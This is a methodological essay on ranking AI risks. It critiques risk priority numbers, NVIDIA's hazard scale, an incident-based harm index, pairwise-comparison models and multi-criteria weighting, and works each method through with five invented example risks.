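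As a result, very different failures can get the same score. Barsalou gives the example of a life-threatening failure that checks are very likely to catch (10 × 6 × 2) and a barely noticeable one that they are likely to miss (2 × 6 × 10), which both score 120. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, counted only 120 possible scores for the 1,000 combinations of ratings. A score of 360 is well below the maximum of 1,000 but higher than the scores of 862 combinations. The failures that score 360 include a safety hazard that affects about one vehicle in three and that designers have a fair chance of catching, and an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they can't catch.

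A one-point change in a rating can also change the RPN by very different amounts, a flaw listed in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). Raising the detection rating by one point adds 100 to the RPN if severity and occurrence are both 10, but only 4 if they are both 2. This matters when people use the RPN to measure progress. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?*, found that hospitals and researchers took a lower RPN as proof of a better process. They recommended keeping the FMEA step in which staff map out the process together, but not using the scores to set priorities.

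The car industry tried to fix the RPN before replacing it. Under the older practice, a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2008), a body of car makers and suppliers, suggested in its manual that the RPN should not be the primary means of assessing risk. AIAG (2019) then announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA, that replaced the RPN with "action priority" tables. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists the same change. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a standard for the wider vehicle industry, also introduced action priority.

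With an action priority table, the team looks up the three ratings and reads off a high, medium or low priority instead of multiplying them. High means the team must act or write down a strong reason why the current controls are enough. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection, so of Barsalou's two failures with an RPN of 120, the life-threatening one is high and the other is low. In the version he prints, a failure rated 9, 4 and 2 has an RPN of 72 and a high priority, while one rated 3, 7 and 10 has an RPN of 210 and a low priority.

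Relabelling the ratings can't change these results, so the tables pass the test of meaningfulness. But someone still had to decide what goes in each cell, and the table is in effect a risk matrix with a third axis, so it can hide large differences just as a risk matrix can. In Barsalou's version, an occurrence rating of 1 always gives a low priority, even with a severity of 10 and the worst detection rating. That is reasonable in car making, where the lowest rating may mean that the failure can't happen. But if a table for AI risks used its lowest band for everything very unlikely, E, the pandemic agent, would get a low priority.

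Wheeler proposed another way to avoid arithmetic, by sorting on severity, then breaking ties by occurrence and then by detection. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, had also offered a ranking method that doesn't convert the categories into arbitrary numbers. Sorting the five AI risks by severity band and then by likelihood band puts C and E joint first, followed by D, B and A. Only D and B are in the wrong order. Sorting does well here because the losses differ by a factor of 500,000 and the probabilities by only 1,800. But the rule is extreme, since no increase in likelihood can make up for a one-step drop in severity. It ranks a failure rated 8, 1 and 1 as a bigger risk than one rated 7, 9 and 9, a result that a reader of Wheeler's column questioned.

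### NVIDIA's scale from 1 to 64

The chip maker NVIDIA rates AI hazards with a formula much like the RPN. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the formula. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists this document among twelve published frontier AI safety policies in its review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. NVIDIA says it is not developing frontier models but could apply the framework to them.

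The company first rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three ratings becomes the model's risk level and determines who has to approve it. Taking the highest rating is legitimate with ordinal categories, provided that a 4 on one scale is about as serious as a 4 on another.

A more detailed assessment then scores each hazard on five factors.

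| Factor | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The risk score is frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability). It ranges from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

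The middle term measures severity but leaves out how many people are hurt and how much money they lose, so a permanent, instantaneous harm gets the same severity score whether it affects one person or a million. "Localised" is a level of predictability, not scale.

If an assessor gives E, the pandemic release, a very low frequency and the top score on everything else, it scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. Voice-clone fraud could plausibly be rated frequent, intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. The two tie, although E's expected loss is 50 times larger. The scores make the fraud four times as frequent as the release and the release twice as severe as the fraud, when the true ratios are 1,000 and 50,000. If the assessor decides that an outbreak builds up gradually, E falls to 10 and ranks below the fraud.

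NVIDIA's template for recording an assessment includes an example score that its own table can't produce. In the example, a model that could spread disinformation scores 49 initially and 5 after controls. The score is the product of a frequency, which is a whole number from 1 to 4, and two sums, each of which is 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. The two highest possible scores are therefore 64 and 48. The 49 may be a slip for 48, which the listed controls could reduce to exactly 5. The fall from 49 to 5 doesn't show that the controls removed nine-tenths of the risk, because assigning different numbers to the same categories would give a different fraction.

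Simkin and colleagues defend the company's approach by arguing that because stakeholders may perceive risk differently, the exact size of each risk "does not provide much insight", and that knowing the relative level across models and types of risk is far more valuable. They want engineers to be able to make trade-offs between, for example, safety and privacy. The formula helps with part of this by making engineers record which factor each control is meant to change. For instance, rate limits slow the onset, and watermarks make the output easier to detect. But relative levels also depend on assumptions about quantity. Whether the pandemic agent ranks above, level with or below the fraud depends on the numbers in the table, and an engineer who trades one risk for another needs to know how far apart they are.

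### Ranking harms from incident records

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank kinds of AI harm with an index they designed for ordinal data. They used the AIAAIC repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. In March and April 2024, experts made 816 annotations, each linking an incident to one of nine categories of harm and one of nine groups of people affected.

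The index needs an order of severity, and Vei and colleagues rank the groups from least to most severe as artists and content creators, subjects, business, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. They call this order illustrative and invite users of the index to choose their own.

For each category of harm, they draw a curve. The horizontal axis adds up the shares of annotations group by group, starting with the least severe, and the vertical axis shows the group's rank divided by nine. The index is the area under the curve. Over the stretch that belongs to the group with rank *k*, the curve rises from (*k* − 1)/9 to *k*/9, so its average height is (*k* − 0.5)/9. Multiplying each height by the group's share and adding up the results gives

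index = (average rank − 0.5) / 9.

Political and economic harms came first with 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Physical and psychological harms followed with 0.73 each. Financial and business harms came last with 0.51, an average rank of about 5.1.

Vei and colleagues' index averages the ranks 1 to 9, which treats every step as equal, although they write that it depends only on the order of the groups and not on the distances between them. Suppose one kind of harm affects only workers (rank 5), and another affects artists (rank 1) and government (rank 8) equally often. Their average ranks are 5 and 4.5, so the harm to workers comes out worse. If harm to government counted as 20 instead of 8, the averages would be 5 and 10.5, and the order would reverse. Vei and colleagues point out that changing the public's severity from 9 to 10 would not affect the results, but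 this is true only because the formula replaces the user's number with its rank.

A larger consequence of ranking groups is that the index depends on who was harmed, not how badly. A death among workers counts as rank 5, and a loss of trust in institutions among the general public counts as rank 9. The group definitions also leave room for choice. Job applicants who knowingly interact with D, the hiring tool, are "users", so the index is 0.61. If the tool screens them without their knowledge, they could be "subjects", the people a system targets without giving them control over it, and the index is 0.17.

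The number of incidents has no effect either, since the formula uses only shares. Human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts in the data, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but tied for sixth out of nine. So the index doesn't measure risk as Vei and colleagues define it, which is probability multiplied by impact.

In one of several checks on the ranking, they swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the order of the groups, up to five times. The new rankings had correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 with one another and with the original. Five swaps is a small change, since reversing the order of nine groups takes 36. In another check, they deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the top and bottom categories stayed the same. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a few records, but this check can't show whether the database misses some kinds of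 incident more than others.

They also calculated the highest and lowest index that each category could have under any order of the groups, and the results are much less reassuring. Political and economic harms can fall to 0.13, while financial and business harms never go below 0.35, so some order of the groups puts the top category below the bottom one. The published order gives political and economic harms 0.85, almost the maximum of 0.86.

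Finally, Vei and colleagues compare their index with the Criticality Index, a measure from cyber risk research, and treat the strong correlation between the two as support. But they also prove that each is a linear function of the other, so the correlation would be perfect, apart from rounding, for any data. None of the checks varies the spacing between the groups.

### Comparing distributions without assuming any spacing

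Some comparisons of ordinal data don't depend on the spacing between severity levels. One risk is worse than another under every labelling that keeps the order if its share of incidents at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one level. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each risk has the larger share at some level, some labellings make the first risk worse and others make the second worse.

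Suppose that the records for three kinds of AI incident look like this.

| Share of incidents | Minor | Serious | Grave | Mean with labels 1, 2, 3 | Mean with labels 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Hiring tools | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Hospital attacks | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Hospital attacks dominate voice-clone fraud because a larger share of them are at least serious (70% against 50%) and a larger share are grave (30% against 10%). They therefore have the higher mean under any labels that keep the categories in order. Hospital attacks and hiring tools can't be ranked this way, because a larger share of the hiring incidents are at least serious (90% against 70%) but a larger share of the hospital attacks are grave (30% against 20%). The hiring tools have the higher mean with one set of labels and the hospital attacks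 with the other, so we can't tell from the categories alone which is worse.

Vei and colleagues' curves are the right tool for this check. One category dominates another, for that order of the groups, if its curve is higher along its whole length. They report that the curves for financial harms and autonomy are the lowest. If those curves never cross the others, the two categories stay at the bottom of the ranking for any spacing, though this would still depend on which groups they put at the top.

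The table compares what incidents are like when they happen, not how often they happen. Likelihood can be included by adding a category for "no loss this year" and putting the remaining probability there. Dominance then ranks none of the ten pairs of the five invented risks, because in each pair the likelier risk has the smaller loss.

Sorting the losses into the three severity bands lets dominance rank two pairs, and both rankings contradict expected loss. D dominates B because both are in the middle band and D is more likely. C dominates E because both are in the top band and C is more likely, although E's loss is 2,500 times larger. Dominance makes no assumption about the distance between categories, but it treats all losses within a category as equal.

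## What does a ranking built from pairwise comparisons measure?

Pairwise comparison uses no categories, so it can't lose information by putting very different risks into the same one. C (the hospital attack) and E (the pandemic agent) shared a cell in the nine-cell matrix, but a judge who compares them directly can choose E. Each answer orders only one pair, though, and judges disagree, so producing one list means combining many answers. The standard methods for doing this also give each risk a score, which is easy to mistake for the size of the risk.

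### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Psychologists developed these methods for things they couldn't measure physically, such as the quality of handwriting. In 1927 Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* used people's inconsistency to build a scale. A person who compares the same two handwriting samples several times doesn't always choose the same one. Thurstone supposed that each look at a sample produces a slightly different impression of its quality, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. He defined the scale so that the impressions of one sample form a normal (bell-shaped) curve around a typical value. The same sample wins nearly every time if the two curves are far apart, but less consistently the more they overlap, so the proportion of wins shows the amount of overlap.

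In the full law, every item has its own typical value and its own spread, and the two impressions in a pair can be correlated. Five is the smallest number of items for which the full equations have a solution, because five items give ten pairs and nine unknowns. Thurstone also gave simpler versions. The simplest, Case V, treats all the spreads as equal, and the distance between two items is then

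S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × z,

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the proportion of judgments in favour of item 1.

Suppose that judges rate C worse than B (voice-clone fraud) in 15 of 20 judgments, and B worse than A (the benefits chatbot) in 16 of 20. The proportions are 75% and 80%, the values of z are 0.67 and 0.84, and the distances are 0.95 and 1.19. Adding the distances puts C 2.14 units above A. Running the formula backwards predicts that judges would rate C worse than A in about 93.5% of judgments, though no judge has compared the two.

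The unit in this calculation is the spread of people's impressions, not dollars or deaths. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value* and described his law of comparative judgment as independent of any physical measurement.

Even as a scale of impressions, the ranking depends on the assumption that people's impressions vary equally for every item. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three handwriting samples. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B, because people's impressions of C vary more. AI risks probably break the assumption too, since people's impressions of a pandemic agent are likely to vary far more than their impressions of a chatbot that gives wrong advice about benefits.

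### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Bradley and Terry published a model in 1952 that gives nearly the same answers with simpler arithmetic. Each item has a positive strength, s, and the probability that item i beats item j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

If C beats B in 15 of 20 judgments, the odds are 3 to 1, so C's strength is three times B's. If B beats A in 16 of 20, B's strength is four times A's. C's strength is then 12 times A's, and the model predicts that C would beat A in 12/13, or about 92%, of judgments. With so few judgments, the prediction is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 73% to 98%.

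When judges have compared many pairs, an analyst finds the strengths that make all the answers most probable. The analyst starts with equal strengths, then replaces each item's strength with its total wins divided by the sum, over all its opponents, of n/(s_i + s_j), where n is the number of times the two items met and s_i and s_j are their current strengths. The analyst rescales the new strengths to add up to 1 and repeats the process until they stop changing. For A, B and C, the first round gives 0.14, 0.36 and 0.51, and the final strengths are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.71.

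According to Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose the Bradley–Terry model, for chess in 1929, and Ford proposed it independently in 1957. Bradley reports that it gives very similar results to Thurstone's Case V in practice, for example in a test of typewriter carbon papers. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews many of the arguments that lead to the formula and adds a proof that it is the simplest model of its kind under plausible constraints. This makes it a sensible default, but none of these arguments depends on whether the judges know anything about the items.

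### Agreement is not size

Both models estimate the distance between two risks from how consistently judges choose one over the other. Suppose all 20 judges say that E is worse than C. In the invented figures, E's expected loss is 12.5 times C's. If E's yearly probability were 0.000044 instead of 0.0005, its expected loss would be $44 million, only 1.1 times C's, but well-informed judges would still all choose E, so the fitted strengths would be the same.

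Those strengths would not even be finite. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates Ford's theorem that the strengths have a unique best estimate only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If E never loses, no chain leads from any other item to E, and the best fit makes E infinitely stronger than the rest, with a probability of winning of exactly 1. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* analyses this case as "separation".

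Analysts can still get a finite number. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025), which ranks texts by how biased their language is, adds a tiny constant to the formula. A cruder fix is to give each side an extra half win. E's strength is then 41 times C's with 20 unanimous judges (20.5 to 0.5) and 401 times C's with 200. Neither figure is related to the 12.5 in the benchmark, and the second is larger only because the panel is larger.

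The fitted gaps can also be in the wrong order of size. B's expected loss is only 1.3 times that of D, the hiring tool, but judges who had seen the figures would all choose B, and the model would put an infinite distance between them. If judges who had not seen the figures chose E over C by 12 to 8, the model would estimate E to be only 1.5 times as strong as C.

An even split is just as hard to interpret. Neither model allows ties in its basic form, so judges who know nothing about two risks have to guess, and their guesses split about evenly. Judges who know both risks well and think them equally bad also split about evenly, so the model gives the two risks about the same strength in both cases.

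People often notice large differences more easily than small ones, which is the best reason to treat the strengths as a rough guide to size. But this gives at most an ordering of the gaps between risks. Measuring how many times worse one risk is than another requires asking people for a ratio, as the analytic hierarchy process does, or including risks of known size in the comparisons as reference points.

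### How many comparisons a ranking needs

A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five risks therefore have 10 pairs, the 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues have 276, and 100 risks have 4,950. If a judge takes about 12 seconds over each pair, judging all 276 takes nearly an hour. If the analyst wants 20 judgments on each pair, the panel has to make 5,520.

Most studies therefore use a sparse design, in which judges compare only some of the pairs and the model estimates the rest. The design has to be connected, meaning that at least one item in every group must be compared with an item outside it. If judges compared A, B and D with one another and C with E, but made no comparisons across the two groups, the data would not show whether C is worse than B. Bradley gives the example of a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters made 372 comparisons but never compared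 versions 3 and 4. The fitted strengths of those versions, 0.229 and 0.143, still predict that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time.

A chain of 23 pairs is enough to connect 24 risks, but errors add up along it and the data can't be used to check whether the model fits. Random pairs are safer. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers can also save effort. In Haak and Schaer's simulation with 1,000 texts of known severity, pairing texts with similar scores always gave better rankings than pairing them at random. A comparison between two close items is informative because its result is hard to predict.

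Showing judges several items at once can also save effort, since a judge who ranks ten items implicitly compares 45 pairs. In Haak and Schaer's simulation, three rounds of ten-item lists produced a ranking that correlated 0.93 with the true order, while 24 rounds of pairs reached 0.92 with eight times the effort. This difference assumes that ranking ten texts takes the same effort as comparing five pairs, which may be optimistic for people who have to think about ten different catastrophes.

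In best-worst scaling, judges see a small set of items, usually four or five, and pick only the two extremes (for harms, the most and least serious) instead of ranking the whole set. With four items, the two picks settle five of the six pairs, because only the middle two remain unordered. With the five AI risks, a judge who picks E as the most serious and A as the least serious settles seven of the ten pairs, leaving only the order of B, C and D open. For the 24 Delphi risks, it would take at least 48 sets of four to show every pair at least once.

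In best-worst scaling, a judge's picks for the most and least serious of four risks imply five pairwise comparisons. Analysts can fit a Bradley–Terry model to these pairs, but treating them as five independent judgments makes the ranking look more certain than it is, because they come from only two picks. Best-worst scaling also can't separate how much judges agree from how far apart the risks are, since judges pick the same risk as most serious whether it leads by a little or a lot.

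### Friedman's study of 100 public risks

The best evidence on how well ordinary people compare real risks comes from *Priorities for Preventive Action*, by the political scientist Friedman. He wanted to know why Americans' priorities seem so unrelated to the danger each risk poses. He suspected that the cause was values, rather than the ignorance and bias that many scholars blame, and tested this by asking people separately about the facts and about their priorities.

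He surveyed 3,000 Americans of voting age online about 100 life-threatening risks. The list included all 69 risks that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, and dangers such as war, terrorism and climate change that could kill many. Each person saw random pairs of risks and compared them on four of nine dimensions, with 15 pairs for each. The dimensions were:

- which risk killed more Americans last year
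- which caused more harm last year
- which is more unfair to the people it harms
- which the federal government has more responsibility for reducing
- which could cause more harm in a particularly disastrous year
- which is more likely to get worse
- which worries the respondent more
- which the government should spend more on in total
- which should get an extra $1 billion

Friedman scored each risk on each dimension by the share of its comparisons that it won, without fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Each score was based on about 400 observations.

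People knew a lot about the relative death tolls. Their ranking of risks by deaths had a correlation of 0.82 with the log of the actual numbers. The average person got 72% of the pairwise comparisons right, and only 8% of people got fewer than half right. The group's ranking was accurate because individual errors partly cancel out when many people answer. Accuracy hardly varied with party, gender or education. It was a little higher for risks that kill very many or very few people, because their death tolls differ more from that of a random alternative, but it was still 69% for risks that kill about 1,000 people a year.

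Terrorism ranked 51st of 100 risks for deaths, about level with bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but third as a spending priority. People also ranked it second for unfairness to its victims, behind child abuse, and second for government responsibility, behind nuclear war. Across all 100 risks, perceived harm alone explained about a third of the variation in spending priorities. Adding unfairness and government responsibility raised that to 83%. In a regression with all the main dimensions, the coefficients were 0.11 for harm, 0.41 for unfairness and 0.34 for responsibility.

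Deaths still mattered, since cancer and heart disease were the top two priorities. The results are correlations, and Friedman grants that people may call a risk unfair to justify a priority they hold for other reasons. But the high priority of terrorism is hard to explain by a belief that it kills many people, because these respondents did not believe that.

### The question decides the ranking

Friedman's respondents ranked the same risks very differently when he asked for a judgment about what the government ought to do instead of a fact about last year. Some other changes to the question made little difference. The rankings by total spending and by an extra $1 billion had a correlation of 0.95, and those by deaths and by harm had a correlation of 0.94.

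The five AI risks can also change places completely. The answers in the table are those of judges who know the invented figures.

| Question about each pair | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Which is more likely to happen this year? | A, D, B, C, E |
| Which would cost more if it happened? | E, C, B, D, A |
| Which cost more last year? (in a year with A, B and D but not C or E) | B, D, A, then C and E tied |
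| Which is more unfair to its victims? | Depends on the judge's values |

A survey that asks which risk is "worse", "more serious" or "more concerning" leaves each judge to decide what to compare. In the 2025 study *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, people ranked three AI outputs by harmfulness, using criteria that covered both offensive content and the promotion of harm. The instructions told them to apply the criteria in any way they felt was relevant and did not ask for their reasons. Two people could therefore agree on the facts and still give opposite rankings.

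Few studies have ranked AI harms by pairwise comparison, and published best-worst studies of AI harms are hard to find. Older risk fields have used pairwise comparison more often. For example, *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) cites an experiment by Mazzuchi, Linzey and Bruning that gathered expert judgments on the risks of aircraft wiring.

The closest large study of AI is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). In June 2023, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, voted on pairs of statements about keeping AI safe, each completing the sentence "I want to make sure…". Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including the top five. The top statement, with a score of 67, was about people understanding AI and not relying too much on something they don't understand. The project sorted the statements into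 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, misuse ranked highest among the specific risks, and "advanced AI", which covers AI taking over, came sixth.

The project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The wording may have produced part of this result, since the sentence is about what people want to ensure, and a broad safeguard completes it better than a particular harm does. For example, the fourth-ranked item, that AI is "used to help (not hurt) people", is hard to vote against. A company can use the ranking to learn which assurances the public wants, but not which harms the public thinks are largest.

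*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), which asked about fears, found a different emphasis. It turned votes by 330 Americans into a ranked list and compared it with the views of 100 influential people in AI from a list by *Time* magazine. The public's main fear was AI getting out of control, while the influential people emphasised regulation. The two surveys differ in date, sample and wording, so the contrast is only suggestive.

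Experts can also produce two different rankings of the same risks. Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel both to rate severity and to choose the three risks that concerned them most over five years. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures, but overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth by concern and 20th by severity. The experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top three from all 24, so part of the gap may come from who was judging. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale didn't capture all of the experts' concerns.

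### Why accuracy on familiar risks may not carry over

Friedman's 0.82 is a poor guide to the accuracy to expect from a survey of AI risks. Friedman expected people to be well informed because they have reasons to learn about dangers that affect their daily lives and can see the results around them. Most Americans know someone who has had cancer or been in a car crash, and they can ask a doctor about their health. Nobody can learn about E that way. People may know victims of B, and a few may know someone a hiring tool rejected, but applicants often can't tell why they were rejected.

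Friedman's third reason was the huge range of death tolls, which makes a moderate misperception harmless. The expected losses of the five AI risks also vary widely, but E's top rank depends on a probability that no one can observe.

Friedman's respondents did well on existential risks such as nuclear war, but he had asked how many Americans each risk killed last year, and they correctly ranked these risks low. A correct answer to that question would also put E at the bottom. He also asked about a particularly disastrous year and about which risks would get worse. Those questions are closest to the worry about E, but they have no known answers to check the responses against. The 72% is therefore evidence that people can compare harms that have already happened, and a panel on AI risks could be much less accurate without anyone finding out.

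### Majorities that go in a circle

A ranking also assumes there is an order to find. Suppose a panel has three equal groups. The first ranks by expected loss and puts E over C over B. The second thinks the pandemic scenario is too speculative and ranks C over B over E. The third cares most about harm to ordinary people today, then about mass death, and thinks hospitals can recover from an attack, so it ranks B over E over C.

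Two-thirds of the panel put E above C (the first and third groups), two-thirds put C above B (the first and second), and two-thirds put B above E (the second and third). These majorities form a cycle even though every judge is consistent. The same cycle is a standard illustration of the problem behind Arrow's theorem on voting.

Both models must place the risks on a single line, so neither can represent a cycle. If judges compare every pair equally often, E, C and B each win half of their comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal strengths and predicts an even split for each pair. A panel that thought the three risks were equally bad would produce the same result, though none of these judges thinks so. If the first group grows to 40% and the others shrink to 30% each, the model ranks E first, C second and B last, although 60% of the judges still put B above E.

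An analyst can detect this with a test Bradley describes, which compares the actual wins for each pair with the wins the model predicts. With three equal groups and 30 judgments on each pair, the test statistic is 10, well above the 3.84 needed to reject the model at the usual 5% level. In Bradley's experience with food tasting and consumer testing, the model usually fits. When it doesn't, one or more of the items often has a characteristic that the others lack and that influences people's choices. This suggests the model may fit poorly for lists of AI risks, where one harm is discriminatory, another is criminal and a third could kill millions.

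The test needs data on enough pairs. If the panel compared only E with C and C with B, the model would rate E twice as strong as C and C twice as strong as B, so it would predict that 80% of judges put E above B. The true figure is 33%, but the error could not be detected from those two comparisons. The prediction that C beats A in 92% of judgments could be wrong in the same way, because it also comes from a chain of comparisons.

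Pooling judges' answers can hide a disagreement between them even when there is no cycle. Thurstone assumed that the judges were not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. In an example Bradley retells, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge strongly disliked the pork from the first diet, and the other liked it best. Their 30 pooled answers showed no significant difference between the diets, but a separate test showed a significant disagreement between the judges. The remedy is to fit each group separately, as Friedman did for political parties. Democrats ranked climate change sixth for spending and Republicans ranked it 69th, so a single national rank would describe neither group.

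The ranking also depends on the algorithm. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) applied four ranking methods to 244,978 votes between pairs of answers from 57 AI language models. It took sets of three models in which a majority preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and counted how often each final ranking kept that order. Bradley–Terry kept it in 77% of cases, Elo (the chess rating system) in 68%, and a method that simulates random walks between the models in only 51%. Elo updates its scores after every vote, so the same votes in a different sequence can produce a different ranking. Bradley–Terry avoids that problem by using all the votes at once. It is therefore the better choice for a survey of risks, where the ranking shouldn't depend on which judge answered first.

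## How does multi-criteria decision analysis combine different kinds of harm?

In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the panel scores each risk, chooses weights for how much each criterion matters, and writes down both. Anyone who disputes the final ranking can then check whether they disagree about facts, which go into the scores, or about values, which go into the weights. Friedman's respondents cared about deaths, unfairness and the government's duty to act, but he could only work out how much each mattered to them afterwards, with a regression.

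### Scores, weights and totals

The panel first chooses criteria, which together should cover every harm that matters exactly once. A panel that lists both "lost wages" and "economic cost" counts lost wages twice. Suppose a panel uses physical harm, economic loss and violations of rights to compare three of the invented risks: the hospital attack (C), voice-clone fraud (B) and the hiring tool (D).

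On each criterion, the panel gives the worst risk 100 and scores the others against it, with 0 for no harm. The scores represent expected harm over a year, so they already account for likelihood. Adding likelihood as a fourth criterion would be a mistake, because a harmless event that happens every day would score points just for being certain. A 50 must mean half as much harm as a 100. If it only means "middling", the total has the same fault as the risk priority number.

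| Risk | Physical harm | Economic loss | Rights | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: hospital attack | 100 | 40 | 10 | 64 | 34 |
| B: voice-clone fraud | 5 | 100 | 20 | 36.5 | 33 |
| D: hiring tool | 0 | 20 | 100 | 26 | 64 |

Next, the panel weights the criteria by comparing swings, meaning moves from 0 to 100 on each scale. It can't just ask whether physical harm is more important than money, because a bruise matters less than a lost pension and a death matters more. The panel gives 100 points to the swing it cares about most and rates the others against that one. If it gives 100 to physical harm, 60 to economic loss and 40 to rights, the total is 200, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. C then scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 64, and the order is C, B, D.

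Another panel might think that the hiring tool's discrimination is three times as bad as either the hospital attack's injuries or the money lost to fraud. It would give discrimination a weight of 0.6 and the other two harms 0.2 each, which produces the order D, C, B. The first panel's order matches the benchmark, and the second panel's order differs from it for a stated reason.

The last step is a sensitivity test, in which the panel changes the weights to see when the order changes. If the first panel raises the weight on rights and keeps the other two in the ratio 5 to 3, D overtakes B when the rights weight passes 0.29 and overtakes C when it passes 0.44. Members who disagree about whether the weight should be 0.1 or 0.25 don't need to settle the question, because both give the same order. In the second panel's scores, C's one-point lead over B is too small to rely on. Each of the three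 risks comes first under some set of weights (B does with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2), so someone with a stake in the result could choose weights that produce the one they want.

Swing weights are specific to a particular list of risks. Suppose the panel adds E, the pandemic agent, and judges its physical harm to be 1,000 times C's. E now scores 100 for physical harm, and C drops to 0.1. If the panel leaves the other two scales alone and keeps the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C's total falls from 64 to about 14. The order of the original three becomes B, D, C, although nobody's opinion of them has changed. The old weight for physical harm is now wrong, because the swing from 0 to 100 on that scale is 1,000 times larger and the weight has to grow to match. A panel used to assigning points like 100, 60 and 40 would have to be willing to assign 100,000, 60 and 40.

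### Weights from a ranking of the criteria

Some panels can agree on which swing matters most, second most and so on, but not by how much. Rank-order centroid weights turn such a ranking into numbers by averaging all the sets of weights that agree with it. With *n* criteria, the weight of the criterion in place *k* is

(1/*n*) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*n*).

For three criteria, the formula gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. If the panel ranks physical harm first, economic loss second and rights third, C scores 73, B scores 33 and D scores 17. The panel doesn't need the formula to put C, B and D in order, because C beats B and B beats D under every set of weights that respects the ranking. To confirm this, the panel only has to check three extreme cases: all the weight on the first criterion, half on each of the first two, and a third on each of the three criteria.

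If the panel ranks rights first, physical harm second and economic loss third, the formula gives D a score of 63 and C a score of 38. But putting half the weight on rights and half on physical harm is also consistent with that ranking, and C then scores higher, 55 to 50. The ranking of the criteria doesn't settle which risk is worse, and the formula hides this by using a single set of weights from the middle of those the ranking allows.

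The formula also gives much more weight to criteria at the top of the list when there are many of them. With 16 criteria, the first gets 54 times the weight of the last.

### Outranking methods

Adding scores across criteria can hide a very bad score on one behind good scores on others. Outranking methods avoid this by comparing risks in pairs, one criterion at a time.

In ELECTRE, a family of methods from France, one risk outranks another if it is at least as bad on criteria that together carry enough weight. With the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C and B are each worse than D on physical harm and economic loss, which together carry 0.8 of the weight. C is worse than B on physical harm, and B is worse than C on the other two criteria, so each is worse on half of the weight. If the panel requires at least 0.75 of the weight, C and B both outrank D, but neither outranks the other.

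The panel can also set a veto, so that a risk can't outrank another that is far worse on any single criterion. A veto at a gap of 70 points blocks both results, because D's rights score is 90 points above C's and 80 above B's. The method then produces no ranking, which is accurate when three risks are bad in different ways but doesn't help someone who has to pick one.

PROMETHEE, a related method, always produces an order. It compares each risk with each rival, adds the weights of the criteria on which the risk is worse, subtracts the weights of those on which it is milder, and averages the results over all rivals. In its simplest form, C and B tie at 0.3 and D gets −0.6. This form uses only the order of the scores, so it works with ordinal ratings, but it counts B's lead of 5 points over D on physical harm as much as C's lead of 100. The panel can fix this by making the strength of a preference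 grow with the gap between scores. If a preference reaches full strength at 50 points, the order is C, B, D again, but this version requires scores whose differences are meaningful.

### The analytic hierarchy process

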